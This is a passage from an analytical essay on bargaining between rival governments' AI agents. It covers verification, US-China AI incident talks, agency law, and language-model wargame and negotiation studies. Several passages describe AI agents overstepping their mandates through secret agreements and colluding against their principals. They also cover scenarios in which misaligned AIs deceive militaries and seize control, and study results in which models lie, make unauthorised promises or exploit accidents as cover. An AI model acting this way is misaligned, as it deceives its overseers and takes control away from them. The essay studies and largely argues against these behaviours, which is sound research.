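A mediator could partly replace the box. Inspectors from a third country might examine B's army, see the weak point and tell A only whether the army is strong. A strong B gains 0.1 from the settlement and loses 0.15 if the inspectors leak the weak point's location, so it would accept a fairly unreliable mediator, as long as the chance of a leak was below two thirds. If B would lose 2 from a leak, that chance would have to be below 5 per cent.

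If the inspectors wrongly certified more than about 11 per cent of weak armies as strong, A would do better to refuse the settlement and make the low offer. Both governments therefore have to trust the mediator, A to be accurate and B to be discreet. Bucknall and colleagues cite nuclear safeguard inspections as a precedent for a similar task in AI, in which outsiders would check how well a developer protects its model without getting access to the model.

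Cryptography can reduce how much either side has to trust a third party. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains that the sender first commits to a value without giving the receiver any information about it, and later reveals the value in a way that guarantees it is the original one.

A could use this method to let B check A's activity logs without handing them all over. Suppose A commits to the logs of 100 servers, and B then chooses ten at random for A to open. If A used 20 of the servers for banned work and the logs record it, B has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 20.

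The commitment stops A from altering a log after B has chosen it, but A could still write false logs beforehand, so the servers would need tamper-resistant hardware to record what they actually do. Bucknall and colleagues say such methods are at an early stage and suggest spot checks of chip shipments as one backup.

A government can even bind itself to a secret rule. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) presents a protocol for this and applies it to prices and auctions, including one case in which only the final outcome becomes public. In a dispute over frequencies, A's agent could commit to a secret rule for dividing them and later prove that its offer followed the rule. B would still need other evidence for facts outside the computation, such as the strength of A's army.

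### When one side expects to fall behind

Even complete disclosure would not solve the problem of shifting power. In the earlier dispute over frequencies, B attacked because A's chance of winning a fight was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and A could not commit to being generous once it was stronger. Fearon identified this problem, and Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power are a common mechanism behind many kinds of war.

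A slower shift in power gives A time to compensate B. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.66, then 0.73, then 0.8, over three periods instead of one. With the same discount factor and loss from fighting as before, B would be willing to wait if A gave it 91, 94 and 87 per cent of the frequencies in those three periods, and 17 per cent in every later one. A would also prefer this to a war if its own loss from fighting were 0.1. A would not have to promise anything about the future, because at each step B could still attack if A offered less.

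Fear of falling behind can also lead B to race. Suppose the first side to build a powerful AI system will get 4 a year and the other will get 1, and that A will be first unless B cuts its safety checks. If B cuts them, each side has an even chance of winning, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Each side can then expect 2, which is 80 per cent of the average of 4 and 1. B races because 2 is more than the 1 it would get by losing, even if A has told it everything about both programmes. Both would do better if A won safely and shared its gains so that each got 2.5, but A would have no reason to share once it had won.

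The obvious remedy is to make the future payment binding. Clifton suggests that the stronger side could commit to compensating the weaker one or to limiting how much stronger it becomes. Advanced AI systems might also perform a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Both sides would have to be sure that the successor had that goal and that neither had kept a more loyal system in reserve. Clifton also warns that a somewhat better ability to make credible commitments could backfire by encouraging governments to issue more threats.

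Slowing the shift requires less technology, but the two sides may disagree about who benefits. Lim and Kok report that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in a September 2026 essay that also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. A pause that preserved the current ranking would calm the leader's fears but leave the follower behind, so the follower would have reason to ask for something in return.

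### Authority, secrecy and distrust

Two governments can agree to cooperate and still leave much undecided, as the dealings between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 show. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

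The NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The agencies also said that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction. According to Lim and Kok, China called the accusation "groundless".

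Twelve days later, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Omitting the most divisive subjects probably made this agreement easier to reach, but it also left the main sources of relative gains unaddressed.

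In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China should have "no illusions" about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Days later, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the incident mechanism was not yet operational. Officials still relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures.

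An official must learn of an incident before warning the other government. Private companies own most advanced AI systems, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. In comments quoted by The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

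Suppose A's agent detects the escaped program at night. It may determine within seconds that hospitals in B are at risk, but the warning could wait while a company reports to a ministry and the ministry finds someone with permission to contact B. A direct line doesn't help if nobody answers. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

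Secrecy rules can further delay the warning or remove the parts that B needs. A's agent may have found the program with a classified sensor, or the agent's technical explanation may fall under export controls. Bucknall and colleagues note that American rules already require researchers to check lists of controlled items, which include encryption software. Governments could prepare a standard message in advance that describes the affected systems and the danger but leaves out how the sender found out. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

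B must also decide whether to believe the message. In the earlier hospital example, going offline for a day meant a loss of 2 and an infection meant a loss of 8. To minimise expected loss, B's agent should take the hospitals offline if it thinks a warning is more than 25 per cent likely to be true. But suppose A also sends a repair program, which prevents the infection if A is honest but gives A secret access if it is a trap, a loss of 40 for B. B should install the program only if it thinks A is more than 95 per cent likely to be honest, because otherwise taking the hospitals offline has a lower expected loss. B could instead accept the warning and write its own repair.

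This supports a claim by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote. He says an alert system does not require the two countries to establish strategic trust first, because it rests on vulnerabilities they share. Designated contacts and agreed categories of incident could help each side work out early in a crisis what the other intends. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that such a channel would be easy to set up but questions whether the governments would use it effectively. He expects it to do little to reduce the competition itself.

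### An unwritten understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

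Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader aim from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The understanding also goes beyond one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

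Al Bayan's *ترامب وشي اتفقا على إبقاء قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي العسكري بيد البشر* reports that Bessent said rivalry over AI would not affect the new understanding. He also argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These positions are compatible because each government has its own reasons to fear a machine starting a war by mistake. But if AI let one side act faster, the other would be tempted to reduce the human role to a formality.

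Nobody has said publicly how either side would detect this. A rule that a human must always take part is simple enough to serve as a focal point, but an observer cannot easily tell whether an officer weighs each recommendation carefully or just approves them all. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations. It is also unclear whether planting hidden access in a rival's networks would count as a major military action. If it did not, the understanding would not restrict A's and B's cyber agents.

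Trump and Xi were likely to have their next chance to settle such details at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected them to meet again. The wider rivalry had continued. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, in which they promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. According to VOA, China responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

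### Research that rivals could share

Rival governments have shared safety technology before. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive details of their weapons.

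Bucknall and colleagues look for comparable subjects in AI safety by considering four risks of joint research. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks and judge that rivals can more easily work together on verification methods and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

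Verification methods check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. They can often confirm what a developer has already said without revealing anything new, so they need not make anyone's models more capable. Developing them together also gives both sides more reason to trust the result. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre may learn about its security, and that one side may build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws.

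Protocols set out good practice that both sides largely know already, so agreeing on them reveals little. One of the paper's examples is a common definition of an AI incident, which the channel between Washington and Beijing lacks. Governments could also agree on standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves) while keeping their own security measures secret. A government may still try to shape a standard to favour its own companies.

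Shared infrastructure is risky because the same computers and software can serve many purposes. A joint computing cluster built for safety research could also be used to train dangerous systems, and either government might tamper with it. Common testing software is safer because each government can use it on its own models without showing them to the other.

Cooperating on evaluations of dangerous abilities is difficult. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own systems. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction and is now part of how some reasoning models work. Tests of a model's ability to attack networks could also reveal what the testers know about such attacks.

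Bucknall and colleagues' assessment is a reasoned judgement about risk, not a measurement. They do not compare the benefits of research in the four areas or advise governments to avoid the harder ones. Their assessment suggests how the United States and China could carry out the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. The two governments could start with procedures for deciding when a model needs testing and with tests for false or biased answers, and leave out techniques for drawing out a model's full ability to attack networks.

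## Whether an agent may cooperate beyond its mandate

Rival governments may forbid cooperation that would benefit both. Suppose A and B have each instructed their cyber agent to press, with the payoffs in the original table. If both agents obey, each government gets 1. Both agents can calculate that mutual restraint would give each government 3, and they could quietly agree to it, although neither mandate permits this.

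### The case for a quiet agreement

Mutual restraint is better for both governments than what they have ordered. They gave their orders only because neither could trust the other, so each would approve of the agreement if it thought it through. Asking for permission would take time, and both countries' networks would suffer in the meantime.

This argument rests only on the governments' interests, so the agent need not claim to know better than its government what is good for the world. But it works only if the agent has understood A's aims, B's agent keeps its word, A's government would approve, and asking that government first would not be worthwhile. If the agent is 80 per cent sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, it should put the chance that all four hold at about 41 per cent.

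### What the agent could get wrong

A's agent knows only what officials have told it about A's aims. The officials may want hidden access because they expect a war they have not mentioned, or because they plan to trade the access away in talks. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 to A if the agent has understood A's aims and −10 if it has not. If g is the probability that the agent has understood them, the agreement is worthwhile only when 2g is more than 10(1 − g), or when g is above about 83 per cent.

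B's agent may also accept the agreement and press anyway, which would leave A with 0 instead of 1. A's agent has the same incentive, because pressing is better for A whatever B does. An agent that breaks its mandate to get the best result for A therefore has the same reason to break its promise to B's agent.

B's agent can work this out too. The agents need another reason to keep the agreement, such as a binding commitment or the prospect of later punishment. Secrecy makes both harder to arrange, because the agents cannot ask inspectors to verify an agreement they are hiding.

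The agent is only predicting that its government would approve, and it may predict this too readily if it wants the agreement. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems cannot settle conflicts between the people they serve, because everyone affected must endorse the process and respect the outcome, and only democratic procedures can achieve this. Requiring democratic procedures is too strict for relations between states, since undemocratic governments also make and keep treaties. But an agreement without any endorsement is fragile, because officials in A could cancel it the day they discovered it, and B's agent might mistake the cancellation for a breach.

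Asking for permission often causes only a small loss. Suppose the agents could start restraining themselves today by agreeing in secret, or tomorrow with permission. Over 30 days, the secret agreement gives each government a total of 90, and asking first gives it 88. Each government loses 2, but A's agent finds out whether it has understood its government correctly. Delay matters much more when the harm would come within minutes.

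### How governments would respond

Governments would delegate less if they expected their agents to make such agreements. Suppose A gets a payoff of 3 from an agent that keeps to its mandate and 2.5 from human staff, who are slower. If an unauthorised agreement would reduce A's payoff by 10, A does better with human staff when the chance of one is above 5 per cent.

Cooperation beyond the mandate would also damage authorised cooperation. B can rely on a mandate it has inspected only if A's agent follows that mandate even when the agent disagrees with it. An agent that overrides an order to press because it sees a better outcome might override an order to hold back for the same reason. Conditional mandates would then lose their value, and so would any understanding between governments that humans must take part in military decisions.

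A defender of quiet agreements could reply that if a company supplied both A and B with agents that had this disposition, each government would get 3 instead of 1. But a government that discovered the disposition could get 5 by replacing its own agent with a faithful one, as it could with the generous agents described earlier, so the arrangement would last only as long as both governments misunderstood the agents they were using.

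### Refusal, warning, open proposals and secret agreements

An agent that thinks an order is mistaken has other options besides obeying it or making a secret agreement.

| What A's agent does | Does A's government know? | Does it rely on B's agent being honest? | Can A's government reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openly refuses to press** | Yes | No | Yes, by giving the task to someone else |
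| **Warns its government that the order is a mistake** | Yes | No | There is nothing to reverse |
| **Openly proposes terms that both governments must approve** | Yes | Only once the terms take effect | Yes, by rejecting them |
| **Makes a secret agreement** | No | Yes | Only if it finds out |

A warning is the easiest of these to justify, because it gives officials information and leaves the decision to them. An open proposal can achieve everything the secret agreement was meant to, provided the agent has permission to contact the other side or its government passes the proposal on. Refusal can leave A worse off, with 0 instead of 1 if B presses. The agent must also refuse openly, because only pretending to press would deceive its government too.

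The case for acting without permission is much stronger when a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose A's agent has orders to carry out an intrusion, but has just learned that the intrusion could shut down hospitals in both countries within minutes, and no official is answering. Hardly any government would want that result. In the payoff table, refusing lowers A's payoff by at most 2. If the disaster would lower it by 200, the agent should refuse whenever it thinks that obeying has more than a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster.

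This justifies refusal, but a secret agreement needs a further argument. If A's action would cause the disaster, A's agent can prevent it by stopping. If B's action would cause it, A's agent needs to warn B, and it can tell its own government that it has done so. Secrecy helps only if one of the governments would forbid the contact, and then the agent can hardly claim that government's approval.

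The hardest case is a panicking government whose leaders would forbid an agreement now but be grateful for it a week later. Making the agreement secretly could save many lives, but an agent with general permission to do so would also do it by mistake. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the agent recognises all of these but also misreads 1 per cent of ordinary situations as emergencies. Only about 9 per cent of the situations it treated as emergencies would be real ones. A rival could also fake an emergency to make the agent stand down. Officials can quickly correct a mistaken refusal if they know about it, but a mistaken secret agreement may continue for months.

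### Colossus and Guardian

Two works of fiction take such agreements to an extreme. Their plots help to show which parts of an agreement matter, though they are not evidence of what AI systems will do.

In the American film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus full control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Both governments agree, and the American president hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The computers begin with simple arithmetic but soon develop a language that no human can follow.

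The two leaders fear that the computers are trading secrets and agree to cut the link. The computers demand it back, and each launches a missile at the other's country. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town. The governments restore the link, and the two computers merge into one system that rules the world and forbids war.

The governments at first authorised the contact between the computers. The computers exceeded their mandates when they refused to let the governments end it. The film also suggests that an agent cannot justify its actions just by pointing to the purpose it was given. Colossus was built to prevent war, and by its own account it has succeeded. But neither government would have accepted peace on these terms, and the mandate did not list everything else they wanted to keep.

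### The treaty in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, the two governments approve the agreement themselves. In one of its two endings, an American company's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 both have goals their developers did not intend. In 2028, the two systems agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Meanwhile, each side's AI persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

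A year later, the two countries end their arms race with a treaty that their AI systems proposed. A single successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems, and its goal is supposed to be for both nations to flourish. The United States replaces its old system under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 has inherited the goals of the two systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

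Open terms and official approval did not protect the governments, because they relied on the AI systems for the information behind that approval. The monitors could confirm that the new system was running, but apparently could not determine its goals.

AI 2027 also describes an honest version of this treaty, which resembles the value handshake mentioned earlier. If developers knew how to set a superintelligence's goals, they could build one bound to carry out a treaty, and both countries could replace their old systems with it in stages. If one country broke the treaty when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the treaty-bound 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as its rival. Secret data centres would also be risky, because the new systems would help to find them. The honest version and the sham could look the same to the public, but in the honest version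 people can check the successor's goals without relying on the systems it replaces.

Earlier in the story, China, three months behind and worried about losing control of AI, offered major concessions for a pause, but the Americans refused because they were winning. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes an arms race that leads both countries to cut corners on safety. In the scenario's other ending, which avoids the disaster, the American company discovers that an earlier system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down (AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, 2026).

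### When cooperation is collusion

Agents collude against their principals when they cooperate for their own goals at the principals' expense. Suppose training has given A's and B's agents the goal of blocking as many intrusions as possible. A continuing low-level conflict is worth 10 to each agent, and peace is worth 2. If they agree to keep the conflict going, the outcome is efficient for them, but each government gets 1 instead of 3. Such agents do more harm to their governments when they are better at cooperating.

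An agreement can also serve the principals but harm outsiders. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that agents working for competing online shops may learn to collude on prices or policies that harm consumers. A's and B's agents could likewise agree to leave each other's networks alone and concentrate on those of third countries. That might satisfy both mandates but would still be wrong from the planner perspective.

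*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that rivals who negotiate mostly with each other tend to reach agreements at the expense of those who rarely take part, as hostile colonial powers did with native peoples. A reader replies that misaligned systems would also be misaligned with each other, while systems that partly shared human goals would be natural allies of humanity. The alliance that forms would depend on the systems' goals and on who could make credible agreements, so a government cannot count on a rival's agent to expose its own agent.

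Secrecy is useful evidence of collusion because loyal agents seldom need it. Suppose 95 per cent of agents are loyal and hide 2 per cent of their agreements, while the other 5 per cent collude and hide all of theirs. If every agent makes the same number of agreements, about 72 per cent of the hidden ones come from colluding agents. A government would therefore have good reason to treat a hidden agreement as a serious warning, even if it thought its agent was probably loyal.

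### Conflict that the principals would not endorse

Agents can also fail their governments by fighting when they should have settled. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call a conflict between AI systems unendorsed if the humans responsible for a system would not, on reflection, have endorsed the conflict when they deployed the system. The timing matters in a case like AI 2027, where generals approve a military build-up in 2028 after their own AI has misled them. Their approval does not show that they would have endorsed the build-up when they deployed the AI.

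An agent that faithfully tries to do what its overseers want can still end up in conflicts they would not endorse, because it may negotiate badly or misunderstand them. It could misjudge how much they would dislike a particular conflict, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Clifton and colleagues point out that such a mistake leads to unendorsed conflict only if consulting the overseers also fails to prevent it. If there were a 20 per cent chance of a serious mistake and consultation caught three quarters of such mistakes, the risk would be 5 per cent.

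They argue that an agent should check its understanding of its overseers' wishes whenever possible, especially before an irreversible step such as starting a destructive conflict. This weakens the case for a quiet agreement, because an agent that suspects its orders will lead to a conflict A would not endorse has a reason to consult A. Consultation may still fail if officials are too slow, or if the agent does not realise that it has misunderstood them.

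Developers may be able to make even a misaligned agent less inclined to fight, so faithfulness is not strictly necessary either. Clifton and colleagues imagine two AI security systems that train side by side, with overseers repeatedly keeping whichever gets the higher reward. If one system can either raise its own reward by 1 or lower the other's by 2, the training favours harming the other system because that creates a bigger lead. This can produce spite whatever other goals the systems develop, and overseers can remove the pressure by not rewarding them competitively.

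The method is limited because it has to work before a system starts behaving well in training merely to protect its other goals, and because spite learned towards one rival might not carry over to others. Clifton and colleagues accept that alignment research may still be the better way to reduce conflict. A less spiteful agent could also collude more easily with B's agent, so a government would still need to know its own agent's goals.

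### What agency law adds

Agency law has long dealt with people who act for others and are tempted to exceed their authority. Kolt, a legal scholar, applies its principles to AI agents, drawing on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American law.

The duty of disclosure requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to tell its principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties. If A's agent learned that B's agent was willing to show restraint, A's government would want to know. A secret agreement between the two agents would breach this duty even if its terms were excellent.

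The duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for its principal's benefit. The agent may not profit from a transaction it carries out for the principal, support the other party to that transaction, or help the principal's competitors. The last two prohibitions are hard to apply to rival governments, because a deal that benefits both sides also helps the rival. But the duty protects the principal, who can consent to such a deal. An agent that proposes mutual restraint to its own government is therefore loyal, even though the rival would also gain.

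Confidentiality forbids an agent to use its principal's secrets for its own purposes or anyone else's. To negotiate in secret, A's agent might have to reveal that it had orders to press, or how well A could detect a breach. It would have no right to reveal either, even with good intentions, though experiments would have to test whether language models respect such limits. Confidentiality is usually compatible with disclosure to the principal, since an agent can tell its government about an offer without telling the rival anything.

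An agent must also stay within its authority, but the law expects it to infer reasonably what its principal wants rather than follow the literal wording of its orders, and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that AI agents that are uncertain about their principals' goals would be more likely to ask. If A's order to press was ambiguous, its agent could interpret it narrowly while waiting for an answer. It could not interpret a clear order to press as permission to make peace.

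Emergencies loosen some of these limits. For example, an agent that cannot reach its principal may appoint a subagent without consent if it must act to protect the principal's interests. By analogy, A's agent could send an urgent warning about the escaped program and report the warning as soon as an official answered. The analogy does not support a secret agreement that continues after the emergency.

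Kolt uses agency law to analyse AI agents but does not claim that it binds them. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, although some scholars disagree. Fines may not deter an AI agent, and its principal may not be able to follow what it does or find out what it knows. Kolt also thinks AI agents should respect interests beyond those of their users. That could justify refusing to harm a third country's hospitals, but a wide duty to society would also give an agent more room to substitute its own judgement for its government's.

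Diplomats are a closer comparison, since they work for rival governments and sometimes see chances for peace that their superiors have missed. If a diplomat exceeds instructions and brings home a draft agreement, the government can usually reject it before it takes effect, whereas an AI agent that secretly agrees to stop pressing changes A's policy at once. A government can also recall or dismiss a diplomat, and it knows roughly what motivates one. It may know much less about what motivates its AI agent, and thousands of copies of the agent could all make the same mistake.

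## How language models behave in such situations

The agents described so far maximise expected utility by definition. A government that deployed an agent today would probably build it on a large language model, whose behaviour comes from its training and its prompt. Such a model may not follow any utility function consistently, so researchers have begun to test how language models treat each other when their interests conflict.

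### Rival leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the test closest to the situation of A and B. In each game, two players chosen from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

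On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

The models' actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude was most reliable when the stakes were low. Its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than its signals 70 per cent of the time at middle levels and 60 per cent at high levels. Its opponents did not adapt to this pattern, although they could see it in the record. If A's agent behaved like this, B could learn little about what it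 would do in a crisis from years of honest messages about minor incidents.

GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly because its opponents exploited its restraint, but won six of the eight games with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn, when Gemini expected a conventional attack. The theory of repeated games broadly predicts this, because a known last turn removes the threat of later punishment. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

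At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose less extreme options but accidents led to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any of them took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

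The rules may partly explain this, because every game ended with a winner and a loser, so each was close to the constant-sum game. The results therefore show that these models can compete ruthlessly when they have a contest to win, but not that they would turn down a deal that was better for both sides, such as mutual restraint in the payoff table.

The models were also playing characters. Payne's briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so when Gemini wrote that its unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its instructions. Payne also suggests that the models may treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because their training data include Cold War writing that treats them that way. A real government's agent would also get its role from a prompt, but a different prompt could lead it to play a different character. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which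 tests theories of international relations on language models, does not claim that the models directly mirror human decision-makers or states.

### Did mutual credibility make conflict worse?

Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when each side believes the other will do what it says. The main evidence comes from the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.

| Pair | Credibility on both sides | Turn of first nuclear move | Length of game |
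|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude against Claude** | High | 4 | 7 turns |
| **GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2** | High | 6 | 40 turns |
| **Gemini against Gemini** | Low | 1 | 9 turns |

Only the Claude game supports the conclusion. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, but they never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Gemini pair had low credibility and made the earliest nuclear move. The three games also used different scenarios, so the differences in their outcomes may have nothing to do with credibility.

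The effect of credibility seems to depend on what a side is credible about. GPT-5.2's opponents expected it to show restraint. Another copy of GPT-5.2 responded with restraint, while Claude and Gemini took advantage of it. In the payoff table, an agent that always restrains itself can be exploited in the same way, but an agent whose restraint is conditional avoids this.

Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them, which is worrying for any channel meant to carry incident warnings. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its rival did not know the escalation was unintended, so the accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. An agent whose only goal is to win may prefer to let its rival misread an accident, so a government that wants its agent to report accidents should say so in its mandate.

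### Advice on arms control

Wargame studies in 2024 found that language models tended to escalate, and in one they could be more aggressive than national-security experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to decisions about limiting weapons. It asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. Versions of each scenario differed in the country receiving the advice and in some of the wording. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

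In 25 of the scenarios, a state had to decide whether to cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. China's GLM-4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview advised against cooperating in 72 and 69 per cent of their answers, respectively. China's ERNIE 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 advised cooperation most often, in 59 and 56 per cent.

A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict whether it would support agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios and never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it rejected arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven models. If A's government tested agents only for readiness to escalate, it could still choose one that turned down useful agreements.

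Models may also have refused cooperation because their only options were to accept or reject it. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. The most useful mandate in the payoff table is also conditional, so a test that leaves out conditional cooperation will make some models look more hostile to agreement than they are.

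Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five answers agreed for only 65 per cent of the arms-control prompts and 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. Both kinds of advice also varied with the country named in the prompt. In otherwise identical crises, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. But it means A and B could run copies of the same model and get different decisions just because their prompts name different countries.

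The models were far less ready to use nuclear weapons here than in Payne's games. Each recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its crisis answers. Payne's games gave the models more opportunities, averaging about 31 choices each. But even if each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, only about 47 per cent of games would include one, compared with the 95 per cent Payne observed. The rest of the difference may come from facing an opponent who escalates, from the scenarios or from the choice of models.

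Jensen and colleagues did not give the scenarios to human experts, so their results show which models are more forceful than others, but not whether any model is more forceful than a human adviser. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which reports 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, also lacks a comparison with human players. It acknowledges that different action labels or payoffs could have changed the results.

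### Secrets, excuses and unauthorised favours

An agent that deals with a rival also has to protect its principal's private information. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested how agents do this when honesty, confidentiality and their task conflict. In a simulated company, AI agents representing different employees had to divide up work. Two could read private messages showing that their employees refused to work with a colleague who had harassed them. One of the two employees had to work with him, and another agent kept asking for reasons.

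The researchers tested nine models in ten runs each, with the same model playing every agent in a run. Their main results on disclosure cover seven models with publicly available weights, or 140 agents for each version of the instructions:

| Instruction about private information | Agents that revealed the refusal to work with the colleague | Agents that did not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71% | 38% |
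| **General instruction to keep private messages secret** | 29% | 20% |
| **Strong and specific instruction** | 1% | 21% |

Clear instructions protected the secret, but deception became more common. Under the general instruction, 135 of the 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from the colleague. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the others by passing off a true fact as their real reason. About half of the 41 had acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false. In a further test with five models, the share of agents making false claims stayed at around 30% when they were told never to lie.

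Some agents revealed the secret without noticing. They checked that a message did not name the colleague before posting it, but the message said that the pairing was the problem, which was enough for a reader to work out the rest. A's agent could make a similar mistake by writing a warning that doesn't mention a secret sensor but includes a detail that only such a sensor could have detected.

An agent that invents excuses may be nearly as harmful to two governments as one that leaks, because the rival will trust the agent less once it discovers the deception. Most of the agents that did not deceive refused to explain themselves. A mandate could explicitly allow such refusals, so that the agent never needs a cover story.

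Refusing to explain did not settle the dispute. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid division of the work, and the other 54 failed mostly because neither agent would give way. When one agent proposed a coin flip, the other usually refused. In one of the two runs where they did flip a coin, the losing agent ignored the result. A lottery could have settled the matter fairly, as in bargaining theory, but nothing bound the agents to accept its result.

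Agents also made promises they had no authority to make. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents offered the other employee's agent a favour that no employee had approved, such as help with a review. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An offer influenced the outcome in only one run.

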